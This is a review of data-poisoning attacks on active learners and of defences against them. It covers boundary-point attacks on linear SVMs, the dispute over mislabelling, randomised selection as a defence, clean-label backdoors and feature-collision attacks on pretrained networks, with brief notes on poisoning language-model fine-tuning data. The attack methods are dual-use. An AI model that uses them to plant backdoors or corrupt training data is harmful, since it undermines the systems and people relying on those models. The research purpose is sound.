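# Attacks that plant items for an active learner to select

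## How an active learner chooses what to have labelled, and what an outsider can add

Active learning is a form of machine learning that uses a model's own predictions to choose which unlabelled items people will label, with the aim of saving effort. A classifier, a model that sorts items into classes such as spam and legitimate mail, often needs hundreds or thousands of hand-labelled examples, and labelling them can be slow. Settles (2010) reports in *Active Learning Literature Survey* that marking up recorded speech word by word can take ten times as long as the recording, and marking up its individual sounds 400 times as long. A model that reaches the same accuracy with far fewer labels saves most of that work.

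The way an active learner selects items makes it vulnerable to attack. Many of the unlabelled items come from strangers, who upload them, send them or type them in. A stranger who roughly knows the learner's selection criteria can build items to match. The learner then sends these planted items to human annotators and trains on the labelled results. A handful of planted items can take up a large part of the labelling budget.

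### One round, from scores to retraining

In the pool setting, which is more common in published work, the learner starts with a small set of labelled items and a large pool of unlabelled ones. The current model makes a prediction for every item in the pool, and a formula called the acquisition function turns each prediction into a score for how useful a label on that item would be. The learner sends the highest-scoring items, as many as the budget allows, to the annotators. The newly labelled items join the labelled set, the model trains on it again, and the next round starts from the new model's predictions. The loop ends when the money runs out or accuracy stops improving. *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) simulated a learner that sent 1% of its pool for labelling in each round and stopped at 10%.

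Settles illustrates the benefit with 400 artificial points in two clusters. A classifier trained on 30 randomly chosen labelled points was 70% accurate, while one trained on 30 labelled points close to the decision boundary (the line dividing the classes) was 90% accurate. The gain was smaller on real text. After 30 labels, a model learning to tell baseball posts from hockey posts reached 81% accuracy with active selection and 73% with random selection.

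In the stream setting, the learner keeps or drops each item as it arrives. One simple rule sends every item whose score passes a fixed threshold to the annotators. Another selects items at random, giving those with higher scores a better chance. An item planted in a pool competes with all the others there for a limited number of places, but if it isn't selected, it stays in the pool and gets another chance next round. An item planted in a stream with a fixed threshold has only one chance, but it only has to pass the threshold and doesn't compete with other items.

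### Three measures of doubt

Most acquisition functions in practical use measure how unsure the current model is about an item. Settles described this approach, uncertainty sampling, as perhaps the simplest and most commonly used, and *Balancing Uncertainty and Diversity of Samples* (2026) still ranks it as the most popular for pools. The classifier gives each class a probability. If p₁ is the largest of these probabilities and p₂ the second largest, the usual scores are:

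- Least confidence: 1 − p₁. The learner selects the items with the highest value.
- Margin: p₁ − p₂. The learner selects the items with the lowest value.
- Entropy: −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, summed over all the classes. The learner selects the items with the highest value.

With two classes, the learner selects the item whose probability is nearest 0.5, whichever formula it uses. The formulas can disagree when there are three or more classes, as these invented items show.

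| Item | Class probabilities | Least confidence | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.44, 0.42, 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| C | 0.46, 0.27, 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.19 | 1.06 |

The entropy of item C, for example, is −(0.46 ln 0.46 + 0.27 ln 0.27 + 0.27 ln 0.27), or about 1.06. A learner with money for one label would choose A by least confidence, B by margin and C by entropy. Margin measures only the gap between the two most probable classes, which are almost tied in B. B has the lowest entropy of the three items because its third class has almost no probability. In C one class is clearly the most probable, so the margin is wide, but the remaining probability is split evenly between the other two classes, which raises the entropy.

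Settles found that comparisons of the three had given mixed results and that the best choice may depend on the application. The choice matters less to an attacker than it appears from the table, because an item to which the model assigns a probability of one third for each class gets the best possible score on all three. An attacker who does not know the formula can therefore aim for even probabilities. An item at (0.90, 0.07, 0.03) scores badly on all three, with a least-confidence score of 0.10, a margin of 0.83 and an entropy of 0.39.

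These scores depend only on the model's predictions, so they do not indicate who supplied an item, or whether the uncertainty comes from a hard case or from a pattern someone added to the picture. The predictions can be unreliable even without an attacker. *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (2026) warns that a biased starting set of labels may distort them.

Diversity-based selection instead picks items that differ from those already labelled, or that together represent the whole pool. Hybrid methods combine diversity with an uncertainty score.

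Some learners try to estimate an item's influence directly. One such score, expected gradient length, is highest for the item whose label would move the model's parameters furthest, averaged over the labels it might receive. Settles notes that one unusually large feature value can inflate this score, and an attacker could cause this on purpose.

### Where outsiders supply the items

An attacker usually needs inside access to tamper with a model's original training set. Zhi and colleagues point out that data arriving after deployment are much easier to reach. A deployed active learner keeps training on those data.

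Online advertising is a current example. Kumar, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing User Safety*, describe a Google filter that looks for offensive pairings of a search query and an advert, in a system that handles about 100 billion such pairs a day. The engineers gave human raters adverts that users had seen and adverts that earlier filters had rejected. They then searched for borderline cases among adverts similar to known offensive ones. Because rating capacity was limited, raters labelled only several thousand from this second group. The system periodically retrains on fresh data. It selects by similarity, so this is not uncertainty sampling, but it still has the conditions an attacker needs: material from outside, scarce raters, a preference for borderline cases and regular retraining.

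Miller, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Learning*, consider active learning promising for network intrusion detection because the classifier can adapt to changing threats and the annotator may recognise a new kind of attack. But a detector has to examine whatever traffic reaches it, so an attacker can send unfamiliar traffic that the learner may select for labelling.

Anyone with an email address can send messages to a spam filter. Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019), in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, describe an attack in which a blacklisted sender fills messages with words typical of legitimate mail. The filter trains on these messages as spam and learns to count ordinary words as signs of spam. In the version that Miller, Hu and colleagues discuss, such messages made up 5% of the training data and caused huge numbers of false alarms. Everything from a known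 spam source went into training, so no active learner chose the messages. The case is still instructive because the messages did come from a spammer, so their labels were in a sense correct.

With language models, outsiders can also contribute data through their prompts. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) lists crowd workers and user interactions among the sources of data that developers routinely use to fine-tune models, that is, to train existing models further. Some of this data becomes preference pairs, in which a person marks the better of two responses to a prompt that may have come from an outsider.

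### What a planted item has to achieve

A planted item helps an attacker only if the learner selects it, an annotator gives it a label that suits the attacker, and training on the item with that label does harm. That label may well be the correct one.

Items designed to be selected can be too ambiguous for people to label. Settles describes a 1992 experiment in which Lang and Baum let a learner generate its own images of handwritten characters for people to identify. Many of the images were hybrids with no recognisable symbol. An attacker who goes too far in maximising the model's uncertainty will produce similar items, and Miller, Hu and colleagues note that annotators may reject items they cannot classify with confidence.

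Even when a planted item is selected and given a suitable label, it may do no damage. A blurred but genuine photograph, correctly labelled, probably helps the learner. Items built to cause harm also differ greatly in effect. In *Pick Your Poison*, researchers trained language models on different sets of poisoned examples, keeping the number of examples and the intended misbehaviour fixed within each setting. The misbehaviour appeared in from 3% to 80% of the test cases meant to provoke it. These examples went straight into training with the attacker's chosen outputs attached, so neither selection nor labelling can explain the spread.

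Changing a planted item to meet one requirement can make it fail another. Adding a pattern to an image changes the model's uncertainty and may make selection less likely, so Zhi and colleagues had to correct for this. Ren, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Defending Utility-Hijacking in Instruction-Tuning Data Selection*, found a related conflict in software that picks the most valuable records for fine-tuning a language model. Rewriting a harmful record to score well tends to remove the harmful part.

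### How selection multiplies influence

Suppose an attacker plants 50 items in a pool, bringing its total to 10,000, and the owner can afford 100 labels. Under random choice, the expected number of planted items among the 100 is 100 × 50 / 10,000, or 0.5, and about 60% of the time there would be none. Now suppose the planted items suit the acquisition function and the learner selects 80% of them. Then 40 of the 100 items sent for labelling are planted. Planted items make up 40% of the new labelled data, which is 80 times their 0.5% share of the pool.

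Ren and colleagues call this multiple the enrichment factor. It is the share of planted items among those selected, divided by their share of the whole pool, which here gives 0.40 / 0.005 = 80. It also equals the selection rate, which is the share of planted items that the learner selects, divided by the fraction of the pool that the budget covers, or 0.80 / 0.01. The second form shows that the factor cannot exceed 100 with a budget of 1% of the pool, or ten with a budget of 10%, even if the learner selects every planted item. Well-made planted items can therefore reach a higher enrichment factor when the budget is tight, which is the usual reason for adopting active learning.

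The multiple applies to the new labels. If the owner already has 900 clean labels, the 40 planted items make up 4% of the enlarged training set, against an expected 0.05% under random choice. How much harm 4% can do depends on the items. Even if they do none, the annotators have labelled only 60 genuine items instead of nearly 100.

Ren and colleagues measured a milder version of the effect. Their attacker wrote many variants of each harmful record, scored them, and submitted the one that scored best while still carrying the harmful content. With a selector that favours difficult records, this raised the enrichment factor from 1.21 to 6.07. The model trained on the selected records refused 94% of harmless test requests, while a model trained on clean data refused none. The records already contained their answers, so the attacker did not have to get them past an annotator, as an attacker on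 an active learner would.

### Control over items and control over labels

An attacker may be able to add items, decide their labels, or both, and published attacks differ in which of these abilities they assume. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), makes this distinction in its classification of attacks on machine learning, where an attacker may control training data with or without controlling the labels.

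An attacker who can only add items has the same access as an advertiser or a sender of email. In the example above, this attacker gets 40 items in front of the annotators, but the annotators are honest. The attack therefore works only if correct labels help it or the annotators make mistakes. Mistakes are most likely on borderline items, which an active learner tends to select. Kumar and colleagues, for example, found that their raters disagreed on borderline adverts.

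A dishonest annotator who adds nothing to the pool can corrupt labels but can't choose which items arrive for labelling. If dishonest annotators do a tenth of the work, they can falsify about 10 of the 100 labels. Common quality checks reduce that number. Kumar and colleagues settled conflicting labels by majority vote and kept labels only from raters who did well on test examples with clear answers.

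The strongest attacker can both plant items and have accomplices mislabel them, but the accomplices may not be assigned those items. If the platform distributes work at random and the accomplices do a tenth of it, they will see only about 4 of the 40 planted items. To get most of them mislabelled, the attacker needs many accomplices or some control over who labels what.

Mislabelling means any wrong label on a selected item, whether the annotator made a mistake or colluded with the attacker. The cause matters when judging an attack, because the attacker has to arrange collusion but needs luck to benefit from honest mistakes. A result that depends on either is weak evidence of what an outsider who can only upload pictures could achieve.

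In a clean-label attack, every planted item receives the correct label for its visible content. The harm can come from an unrepresentative choice of items, as with the spammer's messages full of ordinary words. It can also come from a backdoor, a learned rule that makes the model give the attacker's chosen output whenever the input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger.

To plant a backdoor with correct labels, an attacker might add the same faint pattern to a few hundred photographs of cats, which annotators then label as cats. The pattern appears only with that label in training, so the model learns to associate the two. When the attacker later puts the pattern on a photograph of a lorry, the model classifies it as a cat. The model still classifies photographs without the pattern correctly, so an ordinary accuracy test does not detect the backdoor. Double-Cross (2021), the best-known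 attack on active learning, relies on correct labels in this way. Many older backdoor attacks put the pattern on lorries and labelled those as cats, which requires control of the labels.

A backdoor also requires the attacker to get the trigger into the training data and, later, into the inputs that the finished model receives. Researchers report the result as an attack success rate, which is how often the model assigns the attacker's chosen label to test inputs that carry the trigger.

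### What the attacker can see

How precisely an attacker can design items for the learner to select depends on what it knows about the model. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can calculate the exact uncertainty score of any candidate before planting it. Zhi and colleagues assume this level of access. A grey-box attacker sees only the confidence scores that the model returns for each query, which are enough to calculate least confidence, margin and entropy if the model returns a score for every class. A black-box attacker sees only the predicted label and has to infer the model's uncertainty, for instance by checking whether small changes to an item change its label.

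These terms vary in meaning across the field. NIST reserves white-box for attackers with full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and uses grey-box for a wide range of cases, such as an attacker who knows the model's architecture but not its parameters. Two grey-box attacks may therefore assume quite different access.

An attacker who knows only the model's parameters cannot tell whether an item will be selected. The attacker also needs to know the acquisition function, and in a pool the cut-off depends on everyone else's items and on the size of the budget. In Ren and colleagues' study, the attacker could use a copy of the selector to score candidates and rank them against each other, but could not tell where the cut-off would fall.

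An outsider's knowledge of the model also goes out of date, because each round of retraining can move the decision boundary. For this reason, Miller, Hu and colleagues object to attacks that assume the attacker knows the classifier exactly after each round. An outsider would have to find the boundary again by querying the system intensively before the next labels come in. The number of queries needed grows with the number of features, and a collection of documents or images can have tens or hundreds of thousands of features.

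## Items placed on the decision boundary of a linear classifier (2012 to 2017)

Early research on planted items came from computer security and involved simple classifiers and no triggers. The attacker wanted to make a classifier less accurate in general, or more expensive to train. Zhao, Long and colleagues (2012), in *Sampling Attack against Active Learning in Adversarial Environment*, called this a sampling attack and were concerned with intrusion detection and spam filtering. They described the contest between attacker and learner as a game and tested an adding attack and a deleting attack. Their learner used naive Bayes, which treats each feature of an item, such as each word in an email, as separate evidence for a class. Both attacks lowered the learner's sampling efficiency, meaning that it benefited less from the labels it requested.

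An outsider can add items to the pool or withhold their own, but removing other people's items requires access to the pool itself. Later researchers concentrated on adding items.

An attack on efficiency does limited harm, because a learner that gains little from each label may still become accurate with more labels. Two later groups disagreed, among other things, about whether planted items can do lasting damage or only cause delay.

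### Security systems and the attack of 2014

Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues (2014) argued in *Adversarial Active Learning* that security needs active learning more than other fields do. Criminals keep changing their material to evade and confuse classifiers, so a classifier needs a constant supply of labels for new content. *Scalable Platform for Malicious Content Detection Integrating Machine Learning and Manual Review*, a thesis from the University of California, Berkeley, describes a malware detector that processed more than a million samples collected over two and a half years. In each retraining period, the system chose some of the new samples for a human expert to label. Experts labeled only a small fraction of the samples, but their labels appreciably improved detection.

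In the 2014 paper, a group led by Brad Miller at Berkeley warned that active learning makes additional assumptions, which create new weaknesses, and that it amplifies some weaknesses of ordinary classifiers. For example, uncertainty sampling assumes that items near the decision boundary are hard cases of a kind the classifier will encounter again, which may not be true of planted items. David Miller, Xiang and Kesidis point out in their 2019 review that designers also usually assume that annotators give the true label. Brad Miller's group proposed a software testbed called SALT for studying active learning under attack.

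The group also attacked a linear support vector machine (SVM), which separates two classes with a boundary that is a straight line, or a flat surface when there are more than two features. The SVM places the boundary where it leaves the widest gap to the nearest labelled points on either side. Predictions are least certain for points on the boundary, so uncertainty sampling selects the unlabelled point closest to it. The labelled points closest to the boundary also determine its position. A point planted on the boundary is therefore selected and then strongly influences where the next boundary goes.

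In each round, the attacker found the current boundary and looked for the nearby point that would reduce accuracy most if the learner trained on it. The attacker added that point to the pool, and the learner sent it to the annotator.

### The dispute over wrong labels

David Miller, Hu and colleagues at Pennsylvania State University objected in 2017 that this attacker knew far too much. To work out which point would reduce accuracy most, the attacker used the true joint distribution of items and classes, which nobody has in practice. Anyone who had it could write down the best possible classifier without training one. The attacker also knew the exact boundary after every round, and the demonstration used only two features.

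Their most important objection was about labels. The 2014 demonstration used two equally common classes of artificial points, each spread evenly in all directions around a centre. Class 1 has its centre at (2, 0), class 2 at (−2, 0), and both have a variance of 1 in each direction. The logarithm of the ratio between the two densities is

−½[(x₁ − 2)² − (x₁ + 2)²] = 4x₁,

so a point with first coordinate x₁ belongs to class 1 with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−4x₁)). The best possible boundary is the vertical axis, where x₁ = 0. Even that boundary misclassifies about 2.3% of points, because the two clouds overlap.

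An honest annotator could follow the best boundary and assign every such point to the right of the axis to class 1. Alternatively, the annotator could choose labels at random according to the true probabilities, which would put a point at x₁ = 0.1 in class 1 about 60% of the time and a point at x₁ = 1 about 98% of the time. David Miller's group concluded that the annotator in the 2014 work did neither and could mislabel the attacker's points. They considered this mislabeling crucial to the attack's success.

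That conclusion is an inference, and the group admits that the 2014 paper is not very clear about this. Müller and Böttinger (2021), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Active Transfer Learning*, summarise the same attack without mentioning wrong labels. In their account, the learner selected the planted points with high probability and training on them did serious harm, subject to some constraints.

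If the attack did need wrong labels, it could not rely on annotators' honest mistakes to supply them. Items near the learner's boundary are truly ambiguous only when that boundary is already close to the best one, and early in training it may be far away. If the boundary runs along x₁ = 1, for example, the model is completely uncertain about points there, but 98% of genuine items at that position belong to class 1, so a competent annotator would rarely mislabel them.

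David Miller later softened his position. In a 2019 review, he, Xiang and Kesidis accepted that it is reasonable to assume wrong labels when the annotator is unreliable or an insider.

### How a correctly labelled point can do harm

In an invented example with the same two classes, the learner has only two labelled points, (1, 2) in class 1 and (−1, −2) in class 2. The SVM draws its boundary halfway between them, at right angles to the line joining them. Although both labels are correct, the resulting boundary, x₁ + 2x₂ = 0, is far from vertical and misclassifies about 19% of new items. The attacker then plants one point somewhere on this boundary.

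| Planted point | Label given | New boundary | Items misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | x₁ + 2x₂ = 0 | 19% |
| (2, −1) | Class 1, correct | 3x₁ + x₂ = 0 | 3% |
| (0.2, −0.1) | Class 1, correct | 1.2x₁ + 1.9x₂ = −2.475 | 26% |
| (2, −1) | Class 2, wrong | −x₁ + 3x₂ = 0 | 74% |

Both planted points lie exactly on the old boundary, so uncertainty sampling would be equally likely to select either. With a correct label, (2, −1) turns the boundary most of the way back to the vertical and removes nearly all of the error. The correct label on (0.2, −0.1) hardly turns the boundary but shifts it sideways into class 2, so that the model misclassifies about half of that class. The attacker can therefore do harm with correct labels by choosing the right place on the boundary. A wrong label does much more harm, leaving the model less accurate than random guessing.

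Correct labels can also do only limited harm here. If the annotator follows the best boundary, the vertical axis, every label agrees with it, so a new label can rule out some bad boundaries but never the best one. The attacker can only pick points that rule out as little as possible, or that lead the SVM to a poor choice among the remaining boundaries. A wrong label contradicts the best boundary and can permanently keep the learner from reaching it if the learner tries to fit that label.

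### The boundary projection attack

David Miller and colleagues built an attack that uses no deliberate mislabelling and does not need the true distribution. In each round the attacker takes every item the learner has, labelled or not, and moves it by the shortest route onto the current boundary. If the boundary is w·x + b = 0, an item x becomes

x′ = x − [(w·x + b) / ‖w‖²] w.

This gives the attacker a large set of candidates about which the model is completely unsure. It then plants the one with the lowest expected utility, a score that some active learners use to find the most valuable item. For a candidate i, the score is

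U(i) = Σ_y P(y|xᵢ) · (1/N) · [ Σ_labelled P⁺(yⱼ|xⱼ) + Σ_unlabelled Σ_z P(z|xⱼ) P⁺(z|xⱼ) ].

P is the current model's probability, and P⁺ is the probability after retraining with candidate i labelled y. N is the total number of labelled and unlabelled items. The sum over labelled items includes the candidate.

To calculate the score, the attacker assumes the annotator will assign the candidate to class 1, retrains a copy of the model with that label, and measures how well the copy predicts the labels of all the other items. The attacker then does the same for class 2 and averages the two results, weighting each by the current model's probability for that label. An item with a known label contributes the copy's probability for that label. For the other items, the attacker uses the current model's probabilities in place of a known label. If the current model gives such an item probabilities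 of 0.9 and 0.1, and the copy gives 0.95 and 0.05, the item contributes 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86. If the copy gives 0.6 and 0.4, the item contributes 0.58.

A low score therefore marks a candidate that would reduce the model's confidence in its current predictions. The score is a rough guide to harm, because reduced confidence is an improvement when those predictions are wrong, so the attacker may sometimes plant a point that helps the model.

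The attacker has to retrain the model twice for each candidate. In the experiments it began with 200 candidates, so the first round required 400 retrainings. These need little compute for a linear SVM with about ten labelled points.

This attack makes more realistic assumptions about labels and the true distribution than the 2014 attack did. Its attacker still sees all the learner's labelled and unlabelled items, can add a new item before each selection, and sees the exact boundary after every round. David Miller's group had criticised the 2014 attack for that last assumption. The group's experiments can show whether an attacker with this knowledge needs wrong labels, but not whether an outsider could obtain the knowledge.

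### Two clouds of points

The first experiment used the two Gaussian clouds from the 2014 paper. The researchers generated 105 points for each class. They labelled five from each class to train the first model and used another five from each to turn the SVM's output into probabilities. The remaining 190 points formed the pool. The annotator was a program that labelled each point by which side of the best boundary, the vertical axis, it fell on.

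In each round the attacker added one point to the pool, the learner selected one for labelling, and the model trained again. Under pure uncertainty sampling, the learner selected the planted point every time, although it was one of 191 points in the pool in the first round.

In a single run, the boundary had visibly tilted from the vertical after nine labels. For these two clouds, the best boundary misclassifies 2.3% of points. A boundary through the origin misclassifies about 4% if it leans 30 degrees from the vertical and about 16% if it leans 60 degrees.

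Averaged over ten runs, the planted points raised the error for roughly the first 15 labels. After that the harm faded, and the model settled on a good boundary. Once the current boundary is close to the best one, a correctly labelled point on it may even help the learner refine the boundary. David Miller's group concluded that the attack in effect only delays learning, and thought that mislabelling would probably make the damage last.

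A delay of 15 labels is small for an owner who can afford thousands, but an owner who can afford only 10 or 20 would stop while the attack was still harming the model.

### Handwritten fives and sixes

The second experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits, and the task was to tell fives from sixes. Each image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, and each pixel is a feature. The researchers again started with 105 images of each digit, divided in the same way, and tested the model on another 456 fives and 462 sixes.

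Uncertainty sampling went from the best of the selection rules they compared to the worst when the attack was added. The learner selected the attacker's image in every round, and the attack delayed learning for much longer than it had with the two clouds.

The number of features probably explains much of the difference. A line in two dimensions has only a direction and an offset, so a few correct labels on either side nearly fix it. A flat boundary in 784 dimensions can turn in hundreds of independent directions, so an attacker can keep finding labels that leave most of those directions undetermined. This helps the attacker only once it knows the boundary, which it was given in this experiment.

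The study is small, averaging ten runs on one pair of digits and one type of linear classifier. It is good evidence that an attacker who can see everything does not need to mislabel items deliberately, but it gives little indication of how long the delay would last in a working system.

### Whether a blend of a five and a six has a correct label

In the digit experiment, the researchers used a second linear SVM, trained on the entire data set, to supply the labels instead of a human annotator. It labelled every genuine five and six correctly. It also labelled the attacker's images, some of which were superpositions of the two digits.

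These blends arise from the projection formula. The vector w of a linear SVM is a weighted sum of labelled training images, in which the fives and sixes have opposite signs. Moving a six towards the boundary therefore subtracts some "six" ink and adds some "five" ink, and the result need not look like something a person wrote. The researchers printed four examples, which the SVM labelled 6, 6, 5 and 6.

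These labels are arguably correct, because the labelling SVM applied one fixed rule to every image, made no mistakes on genuine digits, and did nothing to favour the attacker. David Miller's group acknowledges that it "manufactures" labels for the planted images, but considers the process objective.

Many other boundaries also separate all the genuine fives from all the genuine sixes. Some of them would assign a given blend to the other class, and there is no way to tell from the genuine digits which boundary is right. The SVM uses the one with the widest gap, which is a sensible convention. With the two clouds, every point on the plane has a true probability of belonging to each class because the researchers defined the distribution, but a blended digit has no such probability. It also has no writer who meant it as a five or a six.

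*Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997) describes in more detail Lang and Baum's failed attempt to have people label images that a learner had generated. The learner typically asked about a random-looking blur halfway between a 5 and a 7, and people's answers were very inconsistent. Psychologists have found that people are generally inconsistent when they try to say exactly where the boundary of a concept lies.

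Angluin's group distinguished an annotator who answers "I don't know" from one who gives a wrong answer. They reasoned that if a person can't classify a blur, it doesn't matter how the finished model classifies it. That is reasonable for the blur itself, but an active learner also trains on the blur's label. The label can do harm even though it is neither right nor wrong, because it moves the boundary for genuine digits.

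This leaves the 2017 result between two categories. The attack needs no dishonest annotator and no mistake about a recognisable digit. But when the planted image is a real blend, no single label is clearly correct for what it shows, so the attack doesn't fit the definition of a clean-label attack. Human annotators might also have produced different results. If they refused to label the blends, the attack would only waste their time, but if they guessed, their inconsistent labels might do more damage than the SVM's consistent ones. The experiment with the two clouds is clearer evidence that an attack can do harm with correct labels, although the harm was brief.

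Later attackers avoided the problem by keeping their images recognisable. Müller and Böttinger, for example, changed theirs so slightly that an honest annotator would still see the original bird or horse.

### Mixing the selection rules

David Miller's group also proposed a defence in which the learner chooses its selection rule at random before each selection. With probability p, it uses either highest expected utility or random choice. Otherwise, it uses uncertainty sampling as before. The attacker can't know in advance which rule will apply.

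The learner uses uncertainty sampling in a fraction 1 − p of the rounds, and in those rounds it selects a planted item that lies exactly on the boundary. When it uses expected utility instead, it should rarely select the planted item, because the attacker chose that item for its low expected utility. Planted items therefore receive about 1 − p of the labels, or an average of 15 out of 20 at p = 0.25, 10 at p = 0.5 and 5 at p = 0.75.

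With random choice as the alternative, the share is slightly higher. If m of the n items in the pool are planted, the expected share in that round is

(1 − p) + p × m/n.

Rejected items stay in the pool, so m grows. At p = 0.75, after 19 rounds with one new planted item each, about 15 of the 191 items in the pool would be planted. Random choice would then select a planted item about 8% of the time, which raises the chance that the next label goes to a planted item from 25% to about 31%.

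In both experiments, the learner under attack did better as p rose from 0.25 to 0.5 and then to 0.75. On the digits, the error fell quickly and steadily at p = 0.75. Without an attack, the choice of p within this range made little difference, so the defence did almost no harm in these tests.

Setting p = 1, so that the learner relied entirely on expected utility, worked less well. This learner improved fastest at the start, and the attack barely affected it on the two clouds. But it tended to select many items from the same class, and in both experiments it settled on a suboptimal boundary, with or without an attack. Purely random selection also resisted the attack, but it was less accurate on the clouds than the mixed rules were, and it did poorly on the digits when there was no attack.

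One reason to keep uncertainty sampling is that, according to David Miller's group, it is very good at discovering classes that nobody has labelled yet, such as a new kind of network intrusion. Their experiments had two known classes, so they did not measure how much of this ability a learner loses when it uses uncertainty sampling in only a quarter of the rounds. The 2019 review suggests drawing from a wider set of rules, including rules that select the most unusual item or items likely to belong to a class of special interest. Each rule has its own purpose, and the variety makes selection harder to predict.

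### What an attacker who knows p could try

In both experiments the attacker went on planting boundary points, whatever rule the learner used. An attacker who knew about the defence could adapt.

An attacker who knows p still can't tell which rule the learner will use next, so it can't save its items for the rounds that use uncertainty sampling. Waiting helps little, because at p = 0.75 it takes about four times as many rounds to get the same number of planted items labelled, and the learner gathers about three genuine labels for each planted one in the meantime. Using uncertainty sampling in exactly every fourth round would give the same average share, but the attacker could then plant a fresh boundary point in time for each of those rounds.

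If the alternative rule is random choice, the attacker can gain a larger share of the labels by adding many items to the pool. With 190 planted items among 190 genuine ones and p = 0.75, the planted items' expected share is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5, or about 63% of the labels. This loses much of the advantage of attacking an active learner, since the attacker must plant as many items as there are genuine ones. So many similar items would also be easier to notice.

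If the alternative is expected utility, the attacker could design a second type of item that scores well on it. The score depends on the current model's predictions, which are least reliable early on, when the learner has few labels. Even without an attack, the rule tends to choose too many items from one class, which suggests that a high score does not guarantee a useful item. An attacker might worsen this imbalance by adding plausible items from that class. These items could be genuine examples with correct labels, which would make them hard to object to individually.

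At p = 0.75, about a quarter of the labels still go to planted items, and the attacker could also do more damage with these items by recruiting annotators to mislabel them. In the invented example, where the learner had only two other labelled points, one wrong label raised the error from 19% to 74%. David Miller's group expects mixed selection to defeat the attack even with mislabelling, but has tested it only with correct labels.

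## Images and sounds made to look identical to a pretrained network (2021)

The attackers of 2014 and 2017 had to find the learner's decision boundary again after every round. In 2021 Müller and Böttinger, of the German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC, published an attack that doesn't require knowing the boundary, because it exploits a part of the learner that stays the same from round to round.

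### A frozen network with a small trained head

A large neural network has millions of adjustable weights, far too many to learn from a few hundred labels. Owners with small labelling budgets therefore often start from a network that someone else has trained on a large collection. They remove its last layer and use the rest as a feature extractor, which turns each item into a list of numbers called a feature vector. They freeze the extractor's weights and train only a small new classifier, the head, on the feature vectors.

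Müller and Böttinger used ResNet-50, an image network with more than 25 million weights, to turn each picture into 2,048 features. For sound, they used YAMNet. A head with one or two layers then sorted the items into ten classes. The head receives only the features, so it must treat two pictures with the same features alike, even if they look different to a person.

The attacker must know which extractor the owner uses, but not the head or the acquisition function, and has no influence over the annotators. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) considers this kind of knowledge realistic, because most people who adapt a pretrained network start from a standard public one. But *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) warns that such attacks are impractical without exact knowledge of the extractor, since another network may give the planted items quite different features.

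### Moving every planted item to one point

The attacker starts with genuine items and makes a small change to each. For item xᵢ, the change δᵢ is the δ that minimises

‖f(xᵢ + δ) − μ‖₂ + β‖δ‖₂.

Here f is the extractor and μ is a feature vector that the attacker chooses once and uses for every planted item. The first term shrinks as the item's features approach μ. The second penalises large changes to the pixels or the sound wave, and β sets the balance between the two terms. The attacker calculates how each pixel affects the total, adjusts all the pixels slightly, and repeats this up to 500 times for an image. One item took 73 to 113 seconds without a graphics card, so 500 items would take about 10 to 16 hours.

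The method is a variant of feature collision. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) used it in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* to make a model misclassify one chosen test picture. They altered a single training image until its features nearly matched those of the chosen picture. In a test with dogs and fish, adding one such image, correctly labelled, to 1,800 others caused the misclassification in all 1,099 trials and hardly changed the model's overall accuracy. Müller and Böttinger wanted to lower overall accuracy, so they moved hundreds of items from all ten classes to the same point in feature space.

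The attack uses the vector of zeros as that point, because the calculation converged better with it and genuine items almost never have such features. A vector of ones and the average of the genuine features worked less well. Starting from items whose features were already near zero strengthened the attack, as did taking equal numbers from each class.

The altered pictures look almost the same as the originals, and every planted item received its correct label, so this is a clean-label attack. A program supplied the labels, but human annotators, who only have to name the object in active learning, would probably have given the same ones. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites an inspection of 16 attacks in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of the images with altered features and unchanged labels, even though they had been asked to find tampered images.

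### Why the learner keeps selecting them

Labelling an uncertain item normally makes the model more certain about similar items, so the learner then selects different ones. The planted items prevent this because they have nearly identical features but different correct labels. If annotators label one as a bird, the next as a horse and so on through the ten classes, a head can do no better than give each class a probability of one tenth. The entropy is then ln 10, or about 2.30, the highest possible for ten classes, and labelling more planted items doesn't reduce it. If all the planted items were birds, a few labels would be enough to make the model confident about the rest.

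These contradictions arise only after annotators have labelled some planted items, so they do not explain why the learner selects the first ones. The learner probably selects those because the attacker chose zeros for their features. A one-layer head multiplies the features ζ by a table of weights W, adds a list of constants b called biases, and converts the result Wζ + b into probabilities. When every feature is zero, the probabilities depend only on the biases. Software usually starts the biases at zero, and training on a few labels is unlikely to move them far, so the probabilities are nearly even. An attacker can therefore predict high uncertainty without seeing the head.

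Evenly spread class probabilities also score highly under margin and least-confidence sampling, but Müller and Böttinger tested only entropy sampling. A learner that selects for diversity might pick one planted item for labelling and then skip the rest as duplicates.

### Six results, and the headline figures

The researchers used two sets of small photographs, STL-10 and CIFAR-10, and a set of ten spoken commands, such as "left" and "right", from Google's AudioSet. In each test, the head trained on 20 clean labelled items, and the learner then requested 500 more labels from a pool that included 500 planted items. The last column below is the number of genuine items the learner selected plus the 20 starting items.

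| Collection | Layers in head | Planted items selected | Expected by chance | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Genuine labels under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 1 | 100% | 12.6% | 86.2% | 34.7% | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 100% | 1.3% | 43.2% | 26.7% | 20 |
| Audio | 1 | 100% | 1.6% | 25.2% | 14.3% | 20 |
| STL-10 | 2 | 86.0% | 12.6% | 84.4% | 70.0% | 90 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 83.2% | 1.3% | 42.8% | 34.1% | 104 |
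| Audio | 2 | 99.8% | 1.6% | 26.3% | 14.1% | 21 |

With one-layer heads, the learner used its whole budget on planted items. On CIFAR-10, it selected them about 77 times as often as random selection would have.

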